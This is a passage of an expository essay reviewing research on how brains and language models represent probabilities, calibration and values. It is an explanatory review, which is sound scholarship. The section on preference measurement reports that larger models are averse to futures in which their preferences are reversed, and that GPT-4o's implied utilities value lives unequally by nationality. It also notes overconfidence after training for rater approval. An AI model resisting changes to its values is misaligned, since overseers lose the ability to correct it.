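Yang and Shadlen (2007), in *Probabilistic reasoning by neurons*, looked for log odds in the brains of two monkeys. Each monkey saw four shapes, one every half second, and then looked at either a red or a green target to earn a drink. A computer drew each shape at random from a set of ten. Eight of the shapes had weights of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, positive if they favoured red and negative if they favoured green. The other two were trumps, each of which guaranteed that one colour would be rewarded unless both appeared and cancelled out.

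The sum of the four weights was the base-10 logarithm of the odds that choosing red would be rewarded. Weights of 0.9, −0.5, 0.3 and 0.3, for example, add up to 1, so the odds were 10 to 1 and red was rewarded 91% of the time. The shapes could form 715 combinations, too many for the monkeys to memorise easily. After each monkey had done about 130,000 practice trials with four shapes, one chose the better target more than 85% of the time and the other about 75%.

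The researchers recorded from 64 neurons, 45 in one monkey and 19 in the other, in the lateral intraparietal area, a region involved in planning eye movements. Each neuron responds when the monkey plans to look at a particular part of the screen, and the researchers placed one of the targets there. The neurons' average firing rate rose linearly with the log odds that looking at this target would be rewarded. A tenfold increase in the odds added 1.4 spikes a second after the first shape and between 2.4 and 2.6 after each of the others.

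Yang and Shadlen could rule out some simpler explanations. The neurons were not just responding to particular shapes, because the target in a neuron's part of the screen was sometimes red and sometimes green, so the same shapes could count for or against it. They were also not just signalling the monkey's eventual choice, because firing still depended on the log odds among trials that ended in the same choice. The monkey might instead have favoured one target outright after each shape and sometimes changed its mind. Intermediate firing rates would then be averages of high and low ones, but the rates varied less from trial to trial than that explanation predicts.

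But the neurons may have followed only an approximation of the log odds. A shape with a weight of 0.9 changes the log odds by 0.9 if it comes last but only by 0.32 if it comes first, because the shapes still to come may outweigh it. A brain could use a simpler method, learning one fixed score for each shape from how often each colour was rewarded after it, and adding up the scores. Yang and Shadlen acknowledge that such a total would produce similar results, as would the weights they inferred from each monkey's own choices. They also allow that these neurons may encode value or expected reward. An experiment that varied the odds and the size of the drink separately would help to distinguish probability from value.

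The neurons' activity was related to the monkeys' choices. When a single neuron fired one extra spike per second, the monkey's choice shifted about as much as it would for a 26% increase in the odds. The extra spike may not have caused the shift, because the neuron's activity probably varied along with that of many others.

### Activity in the dark

The strongest evidence for sampling comes from a 2011 study of ferrets by Pietro Berkes and colleagues. It relies on the fact that, when beliefs are well calibrated, the posterior averaged over all the evidence one might receive equals the prior. In the earlier rain example, the prior probability of rain was 0.3. The ground is wet on 41% of days, when the posterior is 0.66, and dry on 59%, when it is 0.05. The average posterior, weighted by these frequencies, is 0.3.

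An animal in complete darkness has no visual evidence, so its beliefs about what is in front of it should equal its prior. If activity in the visual cortex consists of samples from those beliefs, activity in the dark should have the same distribution as activity averaged over many natural scenes. The match should improve as the animal learns what the world looks like, and should be worse for artificial images, which it has not learned to expect.

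*Learning probability distributions of sensory inputs with Monte Carlo predictive coding* describes how Berkes and colleagues tested this. They put a row of 16 electrodes in the primary visual cortex of each of 16 ferrets, about four from each age group, and compared activity in the dark with responses to natural scenes, striped patterns and random noise. According to *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)*, the two kinds of activity became more alike with age, and the similarity was specific to natural scenes. A later analysis of the same recordings, in *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex*, found that the match depended on correlations between electrodes, not just on each site being equally active in both conditions.

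*How does the brain compute with probabilities?* considers this the only finding it reviews that may favour a particular code. Berkes and colleagues found a match between whole distributions of activity, whereas a distributed distributional code predicts only that the average firing rates should match. A neuron that fires steadily at 10 spikes a second and one that alternates between 0 and 20 have the same average rate but different distributions of activity. Population codes do not generally predict any match.

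However, the match does not prove that the brain samples. *Where's the Noise?* describes a simulated network with no randomness. As the network learned some sequences, its spontaneous activity also grew more like its responses to them, and the match was better for those sequences than for unfamiliar ones. A brain's spontaneous activity could therefore come to resemble its responses to its usual inputs through learning, without drawing random samples from a prior.

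Ujfalussy and Orbán (2022), in *Sampling motion trajectories during hippocampal theta sequences*, compared the codes more directly. They used eight sessions of recordings from four rats searching for food in an arena two metres square, with 68 to 242 cells per session. The cells were in the hippocampus, where many neurons each fire when the rat is in a particular place. Six to ten times a second, these cells fire in a sequence that traces a short path from just behind the rat to ahead of it. The rat's future position is less certain than its past one, so any code for uncertainty should produce signs of this difference within each sequence.

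The researchers simulated rats that used each code, plus one that represented only the most likely path, and checked which simulation the real recordings resembled. Successive runs followed different possible paths, as sampling predicts, and the researchers found no sign that the cells encoded a whole distribution at any one moment. Consecutive paths tended to veer to opposite sides, which covers the possibilities with fewer samples.

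This is better evidence for sampling than variability alone, because the researchers tested the alternatives on the same data. But it assumes that the cells' probabilities are about the rat's path, and *How does the brain compute with probabilities?* notes that these cells represent more than location.

### Why the theories are hard to separate

The same difficulty affects most tests of neural codes. An experimenter who shows an animal striped patterns knows the angle of the stripes, but the animal's neurons may represent probabilities about something else. In the primary visual cortex, raising the contrast of a pattern makes neurons respond more strongly without narrowing the range of angles they respond to. This is evidence against the idea that the neurons sample possible angles, because higher contrast should make the brain more certain of the angle and the range narrower. But it is roughly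 what we would expect if the neurons sample which small patches of pattern are present in the image. Neurons that sample patches can even look like a population code if one assumes they represent angles.

One proposed test works even if researchers don't know what the neurons represent. They choose three stimuli so that, according to a model of perception, the belief about the third is an equal mixture of the beliefs about the first two. Suppose the first two stimuli give "the bird is on the left" probabilities of 0.5 and 0.99, so the third gives it 0.745. If a neuron's firing rate is proportional to probability, its response to the third stimulus should be halfway between its responses to the first two. The same should be true of a sampling neuron on average. The log-odds neuron described earlier fires 20 and 30 spikes for the first two stimuli but only about 22 for the third, below the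 halfway value of 25. Population codes also use logarithms, so their responses to the third stimulus should not be halfway either.

Another test is to switch off one brain area and record from a second. In a sampling code, silence in the first area would mean complete certainty that whatever it represents is absent, so activity in the second area should become less variable. In a population code, silence would mean no information, so the second area should represent greater uncertainty and its average activity should fall. The proponents also recommend fitting one model to many kinds of data from the same area, because a theory can explain almost anything if its assumptions can change with each experiment.

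The theories could also all be partly right. In *A sampling-based circuit for optimal decision making*, Rullán Buxó and Savin simulated one circuit that draws samples and a second that collects them into a distribution it can use at any moment. After a new stimulus, the second circuit took about 150 to 200 milliseconds to match the correct distribution. If the brain works this way, researchers recording from sensory areas and those recording from decision areas could find different codes and both be correct.

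### Uncertainty throughout perception or only at the decision

Another question is which things the brain represents uncertainty about, as distinct from how it encodes that uncertainty. Koblinger and colleagues describe two possibilities, using the example of someone looking for a bicycle in a crowded parking station at the end of the day. An *opportunistic* representation would include only uncertainty about what the decision depends on, which is where the bicycle is. A *constitutive* representation would also include uncertainty about the colours, the shapes of half-hidden frames and the memory of the morning, whether or not the current task requires it.

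The constitutive approach helps when the task changes. Once the cyclist is riding out, the positions of the exit and of an approaching car start to matter, and a brain that was already tracking them would not have to start from nothing. The approach also lets the brain revise an old conclusion when it gets new evidence. A shaded shape that looks convex under light from above should look concave once the viewer learns that the light comes from below, and a brain that had kept only its best guess about the light would find this revision harder. The disadvantage is that the number of combinations the brain has to consider grows exponentially with the number of things it is unsure about.

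Yang and Shadlen's neurons fit the opportunistic view, since they tracked the one quantity that the monkeys' choice depended on. In a 2020 study of monkeys, Edgar Walker and colleagues decoded uncertainty from neurons in the primary visual cortex, where the cortex first receives signals from the eyes. This uncertainty helped to predict the monkeys' choices even when the picture had not changed. Finding uncertainty so early in perception does not establish the constitutive view, because the uncertainty was about the angle of a pattern, which the monkeys had to judge. The study does not show that the brain also represents uncertainty about things that are irrelevant to the task.

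A fairer test is to ask people about something they could not have known would matter. In some memory experiments, people see several items and learn which one to judge only after the items have disappeared. Koblinger and colleagues knew of only two such studies that could distinguish between the views, and in both, people had kept track of their uncertainty about several items at once. In *Probabilistic representations as building blocks for higher-level vision*, Chetverikov and Kristjánsson (2022) modeled how people search for an odd item among distractors. They used the model to recover people's probabilistic representations of what they had seen, and found evidence that the brain combines information about features with information about locations.

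The two memory studies show that people hold separate uncertainties about several things, but this is less than a full constitutive representation. Suppose the cyclist remembers that her bicycle is either by the gate next to a red one or by the wall next to a blue one. If she stores only 0.5 for "gate" and 0.5 for "next to a red one", she loses the link between them, so seeing a red bicycle by the gate would help her less than it should. Koblinger and colleagues conclude that the behavioural evidence does not yet show that people represent such links throughout perception.

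### Networks that hold a posterior without computing with it

Probabilities might also appear in a brain simply because they help it perform well. Emin Orhan and Wei Ji Ma argued for this in *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in Generic Neural Networks Trained with Non-Probabilistic Feedback* (2016). They trained ordinary networks on tasks like judging the width of the block, giving them the right answer each time but never a probability. The networks learned to weigh their inputs almost optimally. The researchers then froze a trained network and connected it to a larger one that received a third source of information. The larger network also did well, which suggested that the first was passing on its uncertainty along with its best guess.

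*Distinguishing probabilistic from non-probabilistic neural representations*, a paper from the 2025 machine learning conference NeurIPS, retested this claim. Kalburge and Lengyel (2025) give a fuller account in *When sufficiency is insufficient* and explain what the earlier test lacked. A "copycat" network that only passed its inputs along would also let the larger network do well, because the inputs contain everything needed to calculate the posterior and the larger network could do all of the probabilistic computation itself.

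Kalburge and Lengyel therefore add a second requirement, that the network should discard whatever the posterior does not depend on. If sight suggests the block is 60 mm wide and touch suggests 57 mm, the combined estimate is 59 mm with a variance of 0.67. Both figures are the same if sight suggests 58 mm and touch 61 mm. Unlike a copycat, a circuit that holds only the posterior represents these two cases identically.

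In the simplest task, two groups of 50 simulated neurons responded to the same quantity, and each group's response varied in strength, and therefore in reliability, from trial to trial. Kalburge and Lengyel trained a network with 200 units between input and output to estimate the quantity. They then fitted one probe to recover the posterior from those units and another to recover the original inputs. They did the same for a copycat and for a network they had built to hold the posterior and little else.

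The first probe succeeded with the trained networks, but the second generally did too, about as well as with the copycat. The networks had rearranged their inputs into a more useful form without reducing them to a posterior. Other networks, which had to track a changing quantity through noisy observations, discarded some information about earlier observations, but much less than an ideal calculation would. Posteriors were also harder to recover from these networks than from the copycat. The networks still made accurate estimates, which supports Rahnev's point that good performance is weak evidence that a system represents probabilities.

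These results also weaken any argument that rests on decoding alone. A powerful probe can compute the posterior itself, much as the decoder could classify pictures from recordings of the retina. A researcher who reports that a brain area represents the posterior may therefore be describing the probe's computation. Kalburge and Lengyel call this mistake the readout fallacy, and it applies to recordings from the early visual cortex as much as to artificial networks.

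The requirement to discard information may be too strict for brains, which often cannot know what they will need later. Kalburge and Lengyel therefore also test a weaker standard, which lets a circuit keep its inputs as long as a weighted sum of its activity gives the logarithms of the posterior probabilities. The trained networks did not consistently meet this standard either. They met it in the simplest task, but so did the copycat, because the input neurons in that task already formed a population code like the one in the table above. Larger networks, different training or evolution may still produce probabilistic representations where these small networks did not.

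Researchers could apply the same test to Yang and Shadlen's monkeys. Shapes with weights of 0.9, −0.5, 0.3 and 0.3 give the same odds as shapes with weights of 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 and −0.3. If the neurons hold only the log odds, nobody should be able to tell from their activity which set the monkey saw. The original analysis suggests that they do, since firing depended on whether the shapes favoured a target and not on the shapes themselves. But Yang and Shadlen analysed the neurons one at a time or as an average, and a pattern across the whole population could still identify the shapes without showing up in either analysis.

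## How language models represent quantities, probabilities and values

The networks that Kalburge and Lengyel tested had a few hundred units each. Language models are far larger, but when a developer publishes a model's weights, researchers can read and change any number inside it, which they can't do with a monkey's brain.

### Probabilities for the next piece of text

A language model does output explicit probabilities, but they are for the next *token* (a word or part of a word), not for statements about the world. After "The feathers of a raven are", the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The softmax function, which also appeared in McClelland's rain network, turns these scores into probabilities. Suppose that only three words were possible:

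| Next word | Score | Exponential of the score | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| black | 4 | 54.6 | 0.844 |
| glossy | 2 | 7.4 | 0.114 |
| white | 1 | 2.7 | 0.042 |

The 0.844 is the probability that the next word is "black", not the probability that ravens are black. Some of the remaining probability goes to "glossy", even though glossy feathers can be black. The model would also assign "time" a probability close to 1 after "Once upon a", although that phrase makes no claim that could be true or false.

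The program then picks a token, usually at random in proportion to these probabilities, and adds it to the text. Later steps depend on the chosen token and on the model's earlier internal activity, but the 0.844 has no further effect. A truth value in NARS, by contrast, stays in memory, where other rules can use it.

A next-token probability comes closer to a probability for a statement if the prompt is "All ravens are black. True or false?" and the model has to answer in one word. Even then, the model calculates its probability for "True" from the prompt instead of looking it up, which fits the view that probabilities emerge when somebody asks for them.

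### Calibration before and after further training

The first stage of training, *pretraining*, encourages accurate probabilities. The training error for each question is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. Suppose "True" is the right answer to 70% of a group of questions that the model can't tell apart. If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.9 each time, its average error is 0.76. If it gives 0.7, the average error is 0.61, the lowest possible.

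*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) uses a similar idea to explain why pretrained models should also be calibrated about the meaning of whole answers. If a model can tell before it starts writing how likely it is to give each answer, then training could easily have corrected its overconfidence. The paper predicts that *chain-of-thought* reasoning and reinforcement learning can both break this calibration. In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes out its working first and so cannot know its answer in advance. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good answers.

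Rewards could do this if, for example, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0. On these questions, where "True" is correct 70% of the time, a model that says "True" 70% of the time averages 0.58 points, while one that always says "True" averages 0.7. The reward therefore pushes the model's probability for "True" towards 1.

According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), pretrained models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but training them to follow instructions and please human raters worsens their calibration, even when it makes them more accurate. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews earlier work that found the same pattern. One explanation it mentions is that models trained on human preferences learn to ignore alternative answers that could also be correct.

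Calibration is much worse in mathematics. The usual measure, *expected calibration error*, groups answers by confidence and averages the gaps between each group's confidence and accuracy. If a model is 95% confident in each of 100 answers and 60 are right, the gap for that group is 0.35. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found an average gap above 0.3 in every model it tested on mathematical problems, mainly because the models were overconfident. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers increased their overconfidence. These findings are compatible with the good results on multiple-choice questions, since mathematical problems usually require written reasoning.

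Further training does not always do this much damage. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) rewarded the model Qwen3-8B for agreeing with users, and its calibration error rose by 0.006, which was not statistically significant. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) used a model's confidence in its own answers as the reward, which improved calibration without reducing accuracy. The effect therefore depends on what the training rewards. Pretrained models are good evidence that a network can learn well-calibrated probabilities that nobody wrote into it, but an output between 0 and 1 may no longer be a reliable probability once developers train the model for something else.

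### Integers on a line and four circles

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied how three mid-sized models add: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. The models correctly answered between 77% and 98% of the 10,000 possible sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a model's activity for a number is close to a combination of one position on a line and four positions on circles. The line gives the number's rough size. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The circle that repeats every 10 numbers is like a clock face with ten hours, on which 7, 27 and 97 are at the same place. A line and a circle together make a spiral, so they call the whole pattern a helix.

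To add two numbers on a circle, the model would have to add their turns and ignore any complete turn. For 27 + 38, this gives:

| Scale | 27 | 38 | Sum | What the sum means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle of 2 | 0.5 turns | 0 turns | 0.5 turns | The answer is odd |
| Circle of 5 | 0.4 turns | 0.6 turns | 0 turns | It is a multiple of 5 |
| Circle of 10 | 0.7 turns | 0.8 turns | 0.5 turns | It ends in 5 |
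| Circle of 100 | 0.27 turns | 0.38 turns | 0.65 turns | It is 65 or 165 |
| Line | 27 | 38 | About 65 | It is not 165 |

A model could in principle add with the line alone, but the line is noisy, and preliminary tests suggested that GPT-J would be considerably less accurate if it did.

In GPT-J, attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, bring the patterns for both numbers to the end of the prompt. Layers 14 to 18 then build the pattern for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into a score for the answer.

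To check that GPT-J uses these patterns, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced them while the model was running. For example, they could run the model on 52 + 38, replace its activity for 52 with a helix calculated for 27, and measure how much the score for 65, the new sum, rose. Using the activity recorded for the replacement number raised the new sum's score by 8.34 on average at the best layer. The helix, which describes a number with only nine values, raised it by 7.21. A standard statistical summary of the activity, also with nine values, raised it by 6.13, and a smooth curve without circles raised it by 3.09. Removing the helix from the activity hurt addition about as much as removing the activity altogether.

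This is strong evidence that the model adds with these patterns, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines two helices into one, which they suspect uses trigonometric identities. The helix also did worse than the statistical summary on multiplication by 1.5 (5.16 against 6.65), so the models' activity must contain other information about numbers.

Smolensky would have expected part of this result, because the model represents the number 27 as a pattern over many units that no designer chose. But a short formula describes the pattern well, which counts against the stronger claim that the numbers inside a capable system don't correspond to anything people have a name for.

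A model can also hold a quantity in a form that researchers can read and shift without any clear effect on what it writes. Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026), in *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, wrote documents that switched between English and German every three sentences and changed topic every four. In ten models, probes could tell how many sentences had passed since each kind of change, with 84 to 96% accuracy for language and 40 to 53% for topic, where guessing would score 33%. When the researchers shifted the models' activity, a probe read a different count 94% of the time. But shifting the language count from 1 to 2 did not consistently change the models' preference for continuing in English or German. The models did respond to their position in the schedule, so they must have tracked it in a way this shift did not alter.

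### Beliefs about hidden states

Adam Shai and his colleagues looked for probabilities instead of counts. They trained small *transformers*, the kind of network that language models use, on sequences from processes with hidden states. In one process that they use as an illustration, the output is a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, over and over. An observer who knows this but starts at an unknown point can use Bayes' rule to work out where in the cycle the process is:

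| Digits seen so far | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is the random digit | Probability that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Each row is a *belief state*, a set of probabilities over the hidden states. The last two rows give the same prediction for the next digit, but after 0, 1 the observer knows exactly which hidden state the process is in, and after 1, 0 she doesn't. A network that kept only its next-token probabilities would lose this difference.

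Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a transformer on letter sequences from a process with three hidden states and three possible letters. Each sequence has a correct belief state, which gives the probability of each hidden state after those letters. Plotted in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about one state, the belief states form an intricate fractal. The researchers fitted weighted sums of the network's activity to the correct probabilities, and the sums reproduced the fractal. They also reproduced it when fitted to a fifth of the data and tested on the rest, but not when the researchers shuffled which belief went with which sequence.

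In a second process, many of the 36 possible belief states led to the same prediction for the next token. The distances between the network's representations matched the distances between the correct beliefs very well (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and the distances between next-token predictions poorly (R² = 0.31). So the network had kept information it did not need to predict the next token. Only the combined activity of all its layers contained the full set of beliefs.

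These results are some of the best evidence for emergent probabilities. The transformer was trained only to predict letters, with no indication that hidden states existed. A weighted sum of its activity is enough to recover the probabilities, which makes them easier to find than the emergent view requires. But the results come from reading the network's activity, not changing it, and they do not show that the network discarded everything except its beliefs, which was Kalburge and Lengyel's stricter requirement.

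### From small processes to large models

Bayes' rule updates a belief one token at a time, whereas a transformer's attention heads process all the earlier tokens in parallel. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) predicted how this difference would distort the belief states and found those distortions in small transformers. These networks therefore approximate Bayes' rule in a form that parallel attention can compute.

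In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues trained transformers on five processes at once, each with a three-dimensional hidden state. A single belief covering every combination of the five hidden states needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 5 × 2 = 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activity, so the network had kept the beliefs almost entirely separate.

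The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, which made the beliefs depend on each other. Keeping the beliefs separate now gave worse predictions, but the networks still learned separate beliefs first and added dimensions only later. This could help explain how a mind avoids the exponential growth that makes exact Bayesian calculation infeasible. However, the networks had only four layers, and Shai and colleagues say only that it is "plausible" that larger models do the same.

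*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to ordinary language. Jerpelea had a language model, Gemma-2-2B, write 400,000 short documents while he pushed its activity in one of eight directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and at each token there was a 5% chance of moving to a neighbouring one. He then trained a small model on the text alone. A probe of this model recovered the correct probabilities over the eight directions only roughly (R² = 0.49), but it identified the current direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the process and about 13% for guessing.

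A control model trained on text where the direction jumped at random reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the result therefore comes from recognising how text looks under each direction. Knowing which direction tends to follow which added only about 0.08 to the R².

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave long lists of random numbers from a bell curve to Llama-3.2-1B, an existing model trained on ordinary text. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one had roughly the right average and spread, and its internal activity lay on curved surfaces that corresponded to these two quantities. When the average jumped from 300 to 700, the predictions moved quickly, but their spread widened and took about 300 more numbers to return to normal, as if the model had become less certain.

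The researchers also moved the activity in a straight line from the pattern for 300 towards the pattern for 700. The predictions reached an average of 500 but spread out too widely. When the researchers followed the curve instead, the spread stayed much closer to what it should have been. This shows that the shape of the representation affects the output. The result is weaker evidence about how the model forms its beliefs, because the researchers made the change in the last layer, just before the output.

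With ordinary text, nobody knows the correct hidden states, so researchers search for patterns that look like beliefs. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) found 13 candidate patterns in Gemma-2-9B. In each one, the activity seemed to form a shape such as a triangle, with every point a mixture of the corners. For five of the candidates, the mixture predicted the next token better than any single feature did.

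Only one of the five also did well when he tried to change the model's writing by moving its activity towards a corner. It seemed to represent whether a text was in the first, second or third person. It scored 0.42, but one of three random groups of features scored 0.36. Levinson calls the findings preliminary. The evidence for belief states is therefore strong in small transformers with known hidden states, fair for a billion-parameter model reading random numbers, and thin for larger models reading ordinary text. None of these experiments examined the internal activity of a leading commercial model.

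### One number behind many answers

Researchers can study the strongest commercial models through their answers. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single number could predict a model's answers to 16 different questions about the same case. The cases were patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of deception, and social science experiments that might turn out either way.

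Some questions asked how likely something was, and others asked for a decision. For example, the researchers told a model to act if the probability was above one third, to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or to consider a bet that would win 2 points or lose 1. If p is the probability, the bet has a positive expected gain when 2p − (1 − p) > 0, or p > 1/3. A model that used the same probability and followed the instructions should therefore make the same decision all three times.

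The most capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, came close to this. A number inferred from some of their answers ordered the remaining answers correctly 80 to 95% of the time, and adding a second number did not improve the predictions. Weaker models were less predictable and often needed a higher probability to act when the decision was a bet.

This is a demanding test of an as-if description, and the best models did well, but Smolin and Wilder do not claim to have found the number inside the models. In another experiment, with two other models, they had each model write out some reasoning and then asked it several times for a probability. About half of the variation in the answers about a given case depended on which reasoning the model had written. This favours the view that the probabilities emerge during thinking over the view that they are stored in the weights in advance.

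### Neurons that predict success

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) report in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* that language models contain *value neurons*. In reinforcement learning, the value of a situation is the reward a system can expect from it. Here the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the value is the probability that the model will answer correctly.

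The researchers trained a probe to predict whether a model would succeed, using the model's activity before it started to answer. They then removed the inputs that mattered least to the probe. Fewer than 1% of the neurons were enough to predict success about as well as all of them, and the researchers call these few the value neurons.

To test whether the neurons mattered to a seven-billion-parameter model, researchers set 1% of the neurons in one layer to zero and gave the model a math test. Without this change, the model got 75.2% of the problems right.

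| Layer changed | Value neurons set to zero | Random neurons set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% |

Removing the value neurons in layer 2 also reduced accuracy on another mathematics test from 93.0% to 52.8% but hardly affected two tests of factual recall. The model evidently needs these neurons for reasoning.

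That does not show that the model needs these neurons because they represent value. A neuron could be essential to a calculation and also happen to predict whether it will succeed, just as oil pressure is essential to a car and also predicts whether it will finish a journey. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the neurons they chose may overlap with those that have unusually large activity, and they call these experiments preliminary. A more specific test would be to change the neurons' activity slightly and see whether the model behaved as if its chance of success had changed, for instance by checking its work more when the activity was lowered.

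The value neurons' predictions are also only modestly accurate. For a randomly chosen pair of problems, one that a model will solve and one that it will fail, the neurons give the first a higher value 67% of the time, averaged over four models and two tests. Using the length of the question alone gives 62%, and for the smallest model it predicts better than the value neurons.

The researchers also looked for a counterpart to the brain's dopamine signal. They stopped a model after each paragraph of its reasoning and had it finish the problem several times to estimate its chance of success. If the chance rises from 0.3 to 0.8 after a paragraph, the prediction error is +0.5. A small group of neurons, called *dopamine neurons*, predicted these errors. The activity of one peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake. When the researchers used the probe to choose the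 best of four possible paragraphs at each step, three models solved an average of 72.3% of the problems, compared with 66.1% with random choices.

A chance of success is different from a preference. A model might have a 95% chance of solving a sum and a 40% chance of proving a theorem, but we could not infer from this which task it would choose, or whether it would care. The monkeys' value neurons responded to how much a monkey wanted each juice, while the language model's neurons respond to how likely an answer is to be right. Despite their name, the model's neurons are therefore better evidence for learned probabilities than for the theory that a mind chooses by comparing stored values.

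### Preferences that fit a utility scale

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) measured the preferences of 23 language models by repeatedly asking them which of two possible states of the world they would prefer. The states came from a set of 500 short descriptions written for the study, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and the models had to answer "A" or "B".

The researchers then looked for a utility scale that fitted the answers. They gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², so that a model's choices could vary. The probability of choosing x over y is then:

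P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. For example, if x and y have average utilities of 1.2 and 0.6 and variances of 0.5 each, the model should choose x about 73% of the time.

Such a scale fitted the preferences of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sets of three outcomes formed a cycle like the tenant's preferences among the three flats. Their utilities for gambles were also close to the average utility of the possible results, as expected utility theory requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

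Some of the preferences were disturbing. The utilities implied that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although a model may deny such a preference if asked directly. Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed.

Mazeika and colleagues found that probes could predict an outcome's utility from a model's activity, and that in larger models the probes did this almost as well as the fitted scale. They take this as evidence that the models represent utility internally. The result shows that utility can be decoded from the activity, but a probe could succeed by detecting how good people would generally consider an outcome, whether or not the model uses that information to choose.

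*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the measurement with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome, including countries and government policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. But the paper's main finding is a gap between these utilities and what the models do when a preferred outcome is supposed to motivate them. Utilities that accurately predict answers to a questionnaire may therefore be of little use for predicting behaviour elsewhere.

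### Answers that change with the wording

Other studies find that a model's preferences depend on how the question is presented. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gave 30 models choices between a sooner and a later reward, then swapped the order of the two options. Some models chose the same reward both times in fewer than 10% of cases. Random choices would match half of the time, so these models were mostly choosing by position. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites similar findings, including one that measurements of a model's cultural values are highly unstable when the format or phrasing changes.

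Mazeika and colleagues anticipated part of this problem by asking every question in both orders and combining the answers. A model that always chooses "A" then appears indifferent, which is reasonable if the aim is to measure the model's preferences regardless of order. But a utility scale can then fit the combined answers well even when the order of the options determines many of the individual answers.

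A model may also have more than one ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that several rankings predict a model's choices better than one does. Suppose a model follows the ranking x > y > z a third of the time, y > z > x another third, and z > x > y the rest. It will choose x over y, y over z, and z over x, each two-thirds of the time. Each answer follows a sensible ranking, but no single utility scale can fit all three results.

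These findings support comparison-only theories of choice. The low rate of cycles in large models supports value-first theories, but less than it might seem, because comparisons in a fixed context are also consistent. Smolin and Wilder found that framing effects had largely disappeared in the strongest models, but they stated the costs and rewards in the prompt. Their result therefore concerns whether a model uses its probabilities consistently and follows instructions, and does not show that its own preferences are stable.

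An intervention could test whether a model stores a value for each outcome or only compares the options it is offered. Researchers could find the activity that predicts one outcome's utility, increase that activity, and have the model choose between that outcome and each of many others, in both orders and several wordings. If the activity is a stored value, the model should choose the outcome more often over every alternative, by amounts that the utility scale predicts. If the model only compares, the effect should depend on the alternative and on the order and wording of the question.

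## Whether written-out numbers make a system transparent

Researchers who want to change a utility inside a language model have to find it first. In NARS and PLN, the numbers are already written beside the statements they qualify, so many people expect these systems to be easier to understand and control.

Suppose a hospital program gives a patient a 0.7 probability of having meningitis. A doctor thinks this is too high, traces it to a rule about stiff necks, and enters the fact that the patient recently fell off a ladder. The program lowers the probability to 0.2. The hospital can also set a limit, such as not sending home any patient whose probability of meningitis is above 0.05. If a neural network had output only the word "meningitis", the doctor could have disagreed but would have had nothing specific to correct.

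Belle, in *On the relevance of logic for AI*, credits John McCarthy with the idea that if a formal language expresses what a system knows, outsiders can examine that knowledge and improve the system's behaviour by adding statements. Some logics also allow statements about probabilities, so an outsider could add that an event has a probability of at most 0.6.

Most current advocates of this view work on *neurosymbolic AI*, which combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, call it the most promising path to systems that people can trust and whose conclusions they can explain. They argue partly that networks reason unreliably. That claim is less convincing now that language models prove theorems, but the argument about transparency does not depend on it. They acknowledge that a network may break a rule even after developers have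 trained it to follow it. A rule imposed through training is therefore weaker than one that a separate program enforces.

d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, wants to extract rules from a network while it is still learning. With a rule such as "if A then B", a doctor could ask for the smallest change to A that would bring the probability of B below 0.5. The answer is only as good as the rule's *fidelity*, the degree to which the rule matches what the network does. If a rule agrees with the network on 95 patients out of 100, it gives the wrong account of the other five.

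### What the numbers in MYCIN meant

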